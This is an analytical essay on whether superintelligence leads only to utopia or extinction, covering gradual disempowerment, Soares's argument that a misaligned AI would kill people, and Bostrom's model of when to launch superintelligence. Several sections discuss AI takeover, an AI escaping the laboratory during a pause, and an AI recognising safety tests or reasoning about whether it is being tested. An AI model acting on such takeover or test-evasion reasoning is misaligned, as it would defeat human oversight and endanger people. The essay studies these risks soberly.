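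Even if each organization with a dangerously capable AI is very likely to keep its safeguards intact, the chance that at least one fails can be high. If a hundred organizations each have a 99 percent chance of success in any given year, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^100, or 37 percent, for one year and about 0.004 percent for ten. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which they might not be, and one failure would not necessarily lead to a disaster.

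How much one failure matters depends on whether there are technologies that are cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity. Bostrom called the idea that such technologies exist the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, and Nielsen calls them "recipes for ruin". Nobody knows of one. Nielsen's evidence is mostly historical. People used the same physics to make semiconductors and nuclear weapons, and in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had misunderstood one of its ingredients. These cases show that nature can be lethal in ways people don't expect, but nuclear weapons are neither cheap nor easy to make. Nielsen now treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, which seems more sensible than asking whether the hypothesis is true.

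He compares making an AI safe to making matches safe. People prevent fires with fire-resistant materials, alarms, inspections and building codes, not by designing matches that refuse to burn the wrong things. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures. He calls the equivalent work for AI "external alignment" and says that it is slower and more expensive than work on the AI itself, and that companies have less reason to pay for it.

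One objection is that developers could align an AI to be cautious, so that it would decline to invent anything society could not handle. People have sometimes foreseen such dangers, and a superintelligence should be better at it. Physicists conceived of a nuclear chain reaction years before anyone discovered fission, and scientists have given up work on mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of natural molecules, before anyone has made one. But an AI's caution would protect people only if no other AI could make the same invention. Nielsen argues that other groups will build their own superintelligence unless one organization dominates all the others. Measures that reduce the risk of dangerous knowledge spreading can therefore increase the risk of a few people seizing power, and vice versa.

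Aligned AIs could also kill people in a war between governments. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine countries that program huge fleets of drones to attack as soon as an enemy crosses certain lines. Each retaliation crosses another line, and leaders who want to stop look weak. The drones do what their governments told them to. Critch and Tsimerman divide the ways AI might lead to the death of nearly everyone into five categories based on who intends to kill, and only one category requires the AI itself to intend it.

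### Losing influence without a takeover

In gradual disempowerment, people lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over their roles, without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins by observing that these systems serve human interests fairly well today. People steer them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people in ways nobody had to plan. For over a century, about 60 percent of US output has gone to workers as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Businesses serve ordinary people because those people have money, mainly from doing work that businesses need.

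AI would weaken this dependence. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want than one funded by taxes on their wages. A company that insists on human managers loses business to competitors that use AI. The companies that gain can spend their profits influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes it harder to pass laws protecting human jobs. Parents and employers who expect AI to take over a profession stop paying to train people for it, which makes that outcome more likely.

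This route depends on something close to the obsolescence claim, because people who still do essential work keep their bargaining power. If people no longer do such work, their obsolescence can lead to disaster even if alignment is solved and every AI does what its owner wants. The obsolescence claim is still separate from the claim that superhuman AI would bring either safety or catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. If people control all spending at first, and their income then grows by 5 percent a year while the whole economy grows by 30 percent, they will be 2.65 times as rich after twenty years. Most of them might feel they were living in a golden age, even though they would control only 1.4 percent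 of spending.

Absolute disempowerment could result if AI companies outbid people for land and energy. Critch and Tsimerman describe a scenario in which robots acquire legal rights and become most of the world's consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food, and most people starve even though nobody set out to kill them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes Bales's distinction between three forms of disempowerment. AI systems may exercise power over people (domination), undermine their ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the main part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). The people whose income grows by 5 percent a year suffer only disenfranchisement. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on how much it matters that people decide their own future, and reasonable people disagree about that.

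One objection is that people with superintelligent advisers would see this coming and prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that foresight is not enough, because whoever resists loses to competitors who don't. This is persuasive about a single company but less so about a government that can tax all of them. While people still hold political power, they could use it to give everyone a share in the AI companies. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, but it was one before it found oil, and its government still needs people to work, as every government so far has.

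Gradual disempowerment might begin before AI can replace anyone entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If these teams win but their work reflects their human members' values less and less, important work could drift away from what people want even though people still appear to be doing it. However, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption. A long pause would give people time to adapt.

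### Other problems that alignment leaves open

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that not everything depends on alignment. Its "grand challenges" include AI takeover, new weapons and the concentration of power, as well as several problems that would remain even if no AI rebelled and nobody attempted a coup.

| Challenge | Example | Why an obedient AI would not settle it |
|---|---|---|
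| Permanent values | a world constitution that AI enforces indefinitely | people have to choose what it says |
| Digital minds | whether every copy of an AI should get a vote | developers can train an AI to claim or deny that it has feelings |
| Space | the first country to claim asteroids or other star systems may keep them | each country's AI would help that country |
| Competition | countries that cut corners on safety grow faster | each AI would help its owner to win |
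| Public reasoning | AI that can argue persuasively for any claim | it would argue for whatever its user wanted |

The paper accepts that an aligned superintelligence could give good advice on all of these challenges, but says that some will arrive before such an AI does and that some solutions are available only before then. For example, rivals may agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner has little reason to agree afterward.

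Leaders would also have less time to decide. If technology advances ten times as fast, as the paper predicts, people will still think and hold meetings at the old speed. At ten times its actual pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if the Americans had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have made a far riskier decision than the one they reached. AI advisers could save leaders some time, but only if leaders trusted them enough to act on their advice without checking it.

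### Whether a misaligned AI would spare people

According to the two-outcome claim, people die if the first superintelligence is unaligned and takes control. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares defends this for an AI that is completely indifferent to people. His main reasons, which MIRI also gives, are that the AI could use the energy people live on and that people might build a rival to it. He adds that killing people would probably be easier than guarding them forever.

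Soares thinks trade would not protect people either, because a superintelligence could take a person apart and build a better trading partner. People keep cows because they cannot turn the same matter into anything they like better. The number of horses fell dramatically when cars replaced them, and those that remain are alive mostly because some people like horses.

In the discussion under the essay, one critic accepted most of this reasoning about an indifferent AI but doubted that the AI would be completely indifferent. He estimated that killing everyone would increase its resources by only between a trillionth and a billionth. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, which hardly matters over billions of years. He argued that even a very slight regard for people would therefore be enough to save them. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's yearly income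 is about $100, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment and honoring gods that most of them don't believe in.

The low price also revives the argument from trade, with partners other than the people the AI has conquered. The AI might one day meet aliens who would pay a little to find its makers alive. It might also wonder whether its victory is real, since a civilization that kept control of its own AI could create simulated worlds to see how an AI behaves once it thinks it has won. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-million chance that it is in such a test, and sparing people costs a billionth of its resources. Sparing them is worthwhile if the reward for passing is more than a thousandth of those resources, because

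1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

This assumes that the AI takes such remote possibilities seriously and that the testers would reward kindness, neither of which anyone can check.

Soares replied that he meant his essay to show only what an indifferent AI would do. But he thinks that getting an AI to care about people even slightly, and to keep caring as it becomes vastly more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* people. Such an AI might replace people with an improved imitation, which he does not count as survival, much as nature lovers with enough power might redesign wild animals so that they no longer suffered.

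This is a good reply to the hope that an AI would enjoy having people around. It works less well against another suggestion from the discussion, that an AI trained on human culture might learn to leave existing creatures alone. Replacing people would break that rule. Nobody knows whether the AI would keep the rule while redesigning itself.

If sparing people takes so few resources that an AI with a slight liking for them would do it, an AI with a slight dislike of them would kill them. Sparing them also takes few resources only for an AI that has already won. A weaker AI fighting people or other AIs might lose everything by waiting a few days, so the critic thought such conflicts were the most likely cause of human deaths. He put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 percent, not 99 percent.

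Another commenter gave what he called extremely rough probabilities for what would happen if a misaligned AI took over. He gave a 50 percent chance that it would kill more than 99 percent of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill the rest, which makes extinction about 33 percent likely. He later lowered the first estimate to 20 percent. Both commenters still regarded a takeover as terrible, because even if humanity survived, it would permanently lose control of its future and live only as long as the AI let it.

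A third commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the galaxies. He argued that if survival is reasonably likely, it is misleading to tell them that AI will almost certainly kill them, even if the speaker considers losing the future just as bad. Soares denied misleading anyone, because he sees no plausible way for humanity to continue without something he would call death.

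### Whether the middle outcomes would last

The best defense of the two-outcome claim is that the middle rows of the table are possible but temporary. A dictator could lose control of his AI or be overthrown. People who have lost all influence cannot stop AI companies from taking the resources they need to survive, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that gradual disempowerment could end in extinction. Suppose that each year a society in one of the middle rows has a 1 percent chance of dying out and a 1 percent chance of becoming permanently safe and free. After a century, the chance of each outcome is 43 percent, and the chance that neither has happened is 13 percent.

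The calculation depends on change remaining as easy as it has been, but AI might make it much harder. A regime with constant surveillance, obedient machines and values that never drift could be more stable than any earlier government. If its chance of ending were only one in ten thousand each year, it would have a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, which would make it effectively permanent for the people living under it.

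Safe abundance might not be permanent either. Nielsen argues that a civilization has to protect itself from new technologies repeatedly, and that even machines that replaced humanity could be threatened by their own successors. Extinction is the only outcome in the table certain to be irreversible. If safe abundance and the middle outcomes are all unstable, the long-run prediction is eventual extinction rather than one of two outcomes, unless people find a way to make a good society last.

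### Making the claim true by definition

A defender can also rule out the middle outcomes by redefining "aligned". If a dictator uses an obedient AI to enslave his country, or a cultist uses one to make a virus, the defender can say that the AI was never aligned, because a truly aligned AI would pursue what is good for humanity as a whole. Some writers do use the word this way.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to exclude, because each AI may serve its owner well and harm nobody directly. To exclude it, a defender of the two-outcome claim has to apply "aligned" to a whole society, not just to each AI. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to economies and governments as well as to AI, and Nielsen restates the alignment problem as how a civilization can supply enough safety to flourish while keeping humane values. Both uses are legitimate, but they make the two-outcome claim uninformative.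 If a society counts as aligned only when things go well for people, alignment leads to a good outcome by definition.

The new meaning also undermines step 5, according to which alignment is the one technical problem that matters. Alignment would now include deciding who may command an army of drones or who owns the AI companies, which engineers cannot settle by themselves. Stretching the other term, "lethal", to cover a comfortable life without power would also weaken the claim.

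In one version of the claim, an AI that really cared about everyone and was far more capable than all its rivals might be able to prevent coups, dangerous inventions and the slow loss of human influence. This is a substantive prediction, and it could be wrong. The AI would have to be able to overrule governments and other AIs. Its developers would also have to prefer building it to building an AI that obeys them, but companies and governments usually want obedient AI.

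### What AI researchers expect

Most of the people quoted so far have spent years arguing about these questions, so they are not a fair sample of expert opinion. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, they asked respondents to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

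About 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one. The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

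Many researchers therefore take both extremes seriously without being confident of either. Their answers are weak evidence about what will happen, because only about 15 percent of invited researchers took part, and experts in building AI are not necessarily experts in politics or economics. The question was also about how good the outcome would be, not who would be in control, so a respondent who expected people to live comfortably under the rule of machines could have chosen almost any of the five categories.

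## What the argument implies for research and for the timing of AI

People who accept both the obsolescence claim and the two-outcome claim still disagree about what to do. Some want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, or at least delay it, because a misaligned one would kill everyone. Others want to hurry, because an aligned one could cure the diseases that kill tens of millions of people a year. A third group concludes that scientists should work on alignment and leave aging, energy and everything else to the AI.

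The two claims cannot settle this because they leave open how likely alignment is to succeed and how much more time would improve the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares think failure is almost certain and want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they still seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Their pessimism also weakens step 5 of the argument. If nobody can solve alignment in the time available, a chemist who switches to alignment research achieves little and would do better to campaign for more time.

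In his paper, Bostrom argues for hurrying. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence, about 170,000 people a day. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

### Comparing years of life

In the simplest version of the model, people either build superintelligence now or never build it. Let x be the chance that it immediately kills everyone, L₀ the average number of years people have left without it, and L₁ the number they would have left if it went well. Building it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × L₁ is greater than L₀, or in other words if

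x < 1 − L₀ ÷ L₁

Bostrom puts L₀ at 40 years and L₁ at about 1,400, which gives a threshold of 97 percent. He gets the 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy at birth of about 73. This slightly understates the years people have left, because anyone who has reached 30 has already survived childhood. The 1,400 comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year. Someone who never aged and faced a 0.07 percent risk of death every year would live about 1,400 years on average. Rates of 0.05 and 0.08 percent give 2,000 and 1,250 years, and thresholds of 98 and 96.8 percent.

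Small errors in these numbers hardly matter, but it matters a great deal whether the AI can stop people from aging at all.

| Years left if superintelligence goes well | Threshold | Threshold if life is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 100 | 60% | 80% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |

The middle row isn't in the paper, but it follows from the same formula. The 97 percent figure therefore depends on something close to the obsolescence claim, at least in medicine, where AI would have to solve a problem that human biologists have tried and failed to solve.

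The acceptable level of risk also varies from person to person. If superintelligence would leave everyone with 100 years to live, a person who now has 5 years left would gain expected years of life at any risk of catastrophe below 95 percent, while a person with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below 30 percent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch.

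The average also doesn't show who gets the treatment. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. The global average would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the acceptable risk would fall to about one in 80,000.

### When people lose control but survive

A misaligned AI might take over and leave people alive. Suppose that superintelligence goes wrong with probability f, and that in a share s of those cases people lose control of the future but live out their ordinary 40 years. Building it then raises life expectancy if

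(1 − f) × L₁ + f × s × L₀ > L₀

If L₁ is 100 years and people survive half of the failures, the threshold for f rises from 60 to 75 percent. If people survived every failure, building superintelligence would raise life expectancy unless it was certain to fail. Bostrom similarly writes that, on his assumptions, the tolerable chance of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100 percent, because a misaligned AI might not kill everyone.

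The threshold rises because the formula counts only years. In it, forty years under machine rule are worth as much as forty years of freedom, and the permanent loss of humanity's future carries no weight. If life under machine rule is worth nothing, the threshold returns to 60 percent.

Some failures could be worse than death. One commenter on Bostrom's paper feared that an AI aligned only with powerful people would let them keep everyone else in servitude with no escape. Suppose L₁ is 1,400 years and a tenth of failures leave people living 1,400 years that are as bad as ordinary life is good. If the other failures kill everyone, the threshold falls from 97 to 88 percent. If every failure led to such lives, the threshold would be 49 percent.

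### How long to wait

People could also build superintelligence later, once alignment researchers have made it safer. In the next version of the model, their work cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Bostrom derives a formula for the best time to launch, which amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

(d₀ − d₁) ÷ (d₀ + r)

d₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), d₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk is already below this level, the best choice in the model is to launch at once.

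Suppose launching superhuman AI carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 45 percent. About 2.5 percent of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting lowers expected survival by about 1.25 percentage points through these deaths and raises it by 5 through the lower risk. In the model, waiting remains worthwhile until the risk falls to 19 percent. That threshold rises to 69 percent if safety work cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, because waiting then achieves so little, and drops to about 3 percent if the yearly cut is 50 percent.

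Bostrom then adds a discount rate, which makes a year of life count for less the later it comes. At 3 percent a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33. This lowers the threshold from 97 to 44 percent in the original choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. If a successful AI then needed ten years to develop the treatments and get them to patients, the threshold would be about 31 percent. He also allows for life being twice as good after a successful launch, and for risk aversion, since most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately.

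The table gives the recommended wait for several starting risks. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year | 95% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | none | 31.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 92.9 years |
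| Life twice as good afterward | none | 6.7 years | none | 44.2 years |
| Aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 46.3 years |

The paper gives 14.3 years for the top right entry, but a commenter who rebuilt the model got 31.4, which Bostrom's formula confirms.

Bostrom says the best delay is usually modest, even with these complications. That is a fair summary when safety research moves quickly. But when research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, the recommended delay for a starting risk of 50 percent ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on how much people value the distant future and how good they expect it to be. Nobody knows how fast safety research will progress, and researchers disagree about whether the starting risk is nearer 1 percent or 99 percent.

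### Moving fast and then pausing

Safety research may go faster once the dangerous system exists. In a fuller model, Bostrom separates the years before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He assumes safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, because researchers can study the real system and use its help. The rate drops to 25 percent for the next year, then to 5 or 10 percent for five years, and finally to 2 percent. On these figures, the first 1.3 years of a pause almost halve the risk, and each further year reduces it much less.

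Suppose the risk is 50 percent today, AGI is five years away, and safety work cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until then. The risk is 39 percent when AGI arrives, and the optimal pause in the model, 1.3 years, lowers it to 20 percent. If leaders could also choose how fast to develop AGI, the optimal plan would be to develop it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26 percent, accepting six more percentage points of risk to launch five years sooner. But if the risk today is 95 percent, the optimal plan is to keep the five years of preparation and add a five-year pause.

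Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends heavily on a burst of safety progress at the start of the pause, which he assumes but does not measure. His model also places all the danger at launch. An AI able to defeat humanity might escape the laboratory while researchers were still studying it, and the pause would then be part of the dangerous period. He acknowledges in a footnote that there may be no single moment of launch, but he expects the same considerations to apply to a gradual launch.

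In another version, nobody knows the true risk at the start, and researchers run a new safety test each time they cut the risk by a fifth. An AI with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30 percent of the time. The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. This assumes that the AI can't recognize the tests.

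### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the date of AGI. He lists many ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to secret military projects or to less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent, or governments might build an oppressive surveillance system to enforce it. A pause that came too early might make people less willing to accept a later one that would do more good.

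He finds a voluntary pause by the leading company relatively attractive, because no government has to enforce it and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the leader is currently only a few months ahead, while the best pause in his model is often 1.3 years or more. A pause that long would require rivals to cooperate or governments to intervene, which would bring back many of the dangers he lists.

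A commenter who favors a pause replied that several items on the list describe pauses that fail. If developers carry on in secret, for example, the problem is poor enforcement, which an effective agreement would avoid. That is true, but anyone deciding whether to push for a pause has to consider the chance that it would fail.

### Objections to counting only the living

Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the far future. The new paper counts only people already alive, and leaves future generations to a later analysis that he says he may never write. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses him of setting up a way to avoid responsibility. Häggström argues that the paper makes a stirring case for speed, but if anyone objects to its recklessness, Bostrom can answer that he only calculated what one moral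 view implies.

Häggström also objects that the paper measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He suspects that hardly any ordinary people would accept a 20 percent or even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he is shocked that the paper doesn't mention consent. He particularly worries that the paper will encourage Amodei, who already wants Anthropic to push ahead.

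Bostrom answered similar complaints in the discussion of his paper. He said he doesn't endorse this moral view all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more complicated view and is worth examining separately. In the surgery comparison, the patient makes the final decision, and an analysis of the risks can inform it. He accepted that people would probably quote the paper out of context. His defense is reasonable for a philosophical exercise, but another critic pointed out that the paper presents the surgery comparison as the appropriate one without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count.

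The same critic argued that, by this reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who may live in the distant future. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. Another commenter cited a survey in which people asked in the plainest terms did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

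Even a modest concern for future generations changes the result. The commenter who corrected the table calculated what would happen if people gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. People alive today could still expect 1,008 years of life instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to about 6 percent. If they gave up half, the wait would be at least 28 years in every case the commenter considered, except where waiting doesn't reduce the risk at all. (In that case no sacrifice would help.)

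He also compared a 97 percent chance that everyone dies with a policy of killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The two are equal under the simple model, but nearly everyone would find the second monstrous, and the first is worse for humanity because it will probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97 percent risk acceptable and had claimed only that life expectancy rises at any risk below that level. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance.

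The optimal wait in the model will be shorter next year than it is now, because the risk will have fallen by then. A commenter was therefore mistaken to argue that if the model gives a three-year wait today, it will give the same answer next year and the launch will never come. Bostrom himself raises a more realistic worry, that the people in charge will always be young and healthy enough to prefer another delay.

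### Aging, cultivated meat and other long projects

Suppose a biologist expects to need twenty years to develop a treatment for aging, and an AGI arrives in ten. If the AGI is aligned and makes human skill obsolete, it will probably develop the treatment before she does. If it is misaligned and kills everyone, her treatment will save nobody. In both cases she might have done more good by working on alignment.

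People make a similar argument about cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without raising and killing animals. According to *the future will be weirder than that*, the only plausible futures are one in which AI progress slows down and one in which superintelligence changes the world beyond recognition, so a future with both transformative AI and factory farms is implausible. If so, a campaigner who expects cultivated meat to replace animal farming in thirty years should care mainly about what happens with AI.

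The argument makes a stronger case that AI could develop meat substitutes than that it would end animal farming. A superintelligence could presumably make a cheap steak without a cow, but farming would end only if the AI's owners preferred that steak or cared enough about animals to ban the alternative. An AI that faithfully served people who liked traditional farming might help them continue it. Persuading people to care about animals could therefore remain valuable even if AI made research on growing muscle cells obsolete.

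The most obvious reason to continue other research is that AGI may come late, either because progress stalls or because governments delay it. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, the odds that a project finishes before AGI arrives depend on how long the project takes.

| Chance of AGI each year | Years until AGI is as likely as not | Chance that a 5-year project finishes first | Chance that a 20-year project finishes first |
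|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 59% | 12% |
| 3% | 23 | 86% | 54% |
| 1% | 69 | 95% | 82% |

If governments banned superintelligence, the world would move toward the bottom row of the table. People who campaign for a ban therefore have a reason to want aging research to continue, since AI would not take over that research if their campaign succeeded.

Results that arrive before AGI also help people and animals in the meantime. A malaria vaccine that comes five years before an AI could have designed it saves children who would otherwise have died in those five years. The argument for abandoning other research is much stronger for a cure that scientists don't expect until 2200, because an AGI that arrived in 2040 could make nearly all of the work toward it redundant.

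Some research might become more valuable when AGI arrives. If physical experiments limit how fast an AI can make discoveries, a long study that began in 2026 would give it data it could otherwise get only by waiting. A biologist who thinks AGI is close could start trials that take many years, or collect blood samples from people whose health will be tracked over time. She would have less reason to spend those years on theory, because the AI could redo that work quickly.

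### How much narrow AI could do

Developers might also get many of the benefits from narrow AI, which does one kind of job, without building an AGI. A program that predicts how proteins fold doesn't need to plan a business or understand politics. Supporters of this approach sometimes compare AGI to stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue but are especially liable to become cancerous. The body keeps relatively few of them and relies on specialized cells for most of its work.

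Narrow AI would be particularly useful against aging if it could predict a drug's long-term effects. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson experiments on himself in the hope of living indefinitely. A comment on *dath ilan is currently getting along pretty well without AGI* criticizes him for relying on biomarkers that may stop tracking aging once people try to improve them. The commenter thinks a more advanced version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, might let researchers judge such treatments without waiting for people to grow old. Such a program would be limited by the same shortage of data as an AGI.

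Changes unrelated to AI could also help. *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI* describes a future in which a prediction market replaces the long American drug approval process. People would bet on whether a drug is safe and effective, and private insurers would cover the liability. This might be faster, but bettors would still need evidence from patients.

Narrow AI isn't automatically safe, since a model trained only on viral genomes could help someone design a pandemic virus. It would also probably bring fewer benefits than an aligned superintelligence, and bring them more slowly. Someone who is dying now might reasonably care about that difference, although some people who are dying, or whose relatives are, still favor caution because a mistake with AGI could be irreversible.

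Success against aging would also weaken the case for hurrying. If people could expect 200 more years without superintelligence, the threshold in Bostrom's simplest model would fall from 97 to 86 percent. With a 3 percent discount rate, it would fall from 44 to 12 percent. Bostrom agrees that even an expected medical breakthrough could justify a much longer wait. For instance, if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in fifty years, when it was much safer.

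Several commenters complained that the paper never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity research is, and that it leaves out cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom replied that progress in either field would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline, but that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and longevity research has been slow so far. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence will speed up that research, and considers this another reason to pause late.

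### Choosing between aging and alignment

The biologist's choice depends on how much she could achieve in each field as well as on when AGI arrives. Suppose that twenty years of her work would bring forward a treatment for aging by one day and save 100,000 lives, but only if she finished before AGI arrived. With a 10 percent chance of AGI each year, she would save 12,000 lives on average. To do as much good for the eight billion people now alive, her work on alignment would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1.5 in a million. With a 1 percent chance of AGI each year, the reduction would have to be about 10 in a million.

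If she also cares about future generations, a much smaller reduction would be enough. Alignment research can also be wasted, because AGI might never arrive, or might arrive so late and work so differently that today's methods no longer apply. Nobody can measure changes in risk this small. A gifted biologist may also be only mediocre at alignment research.
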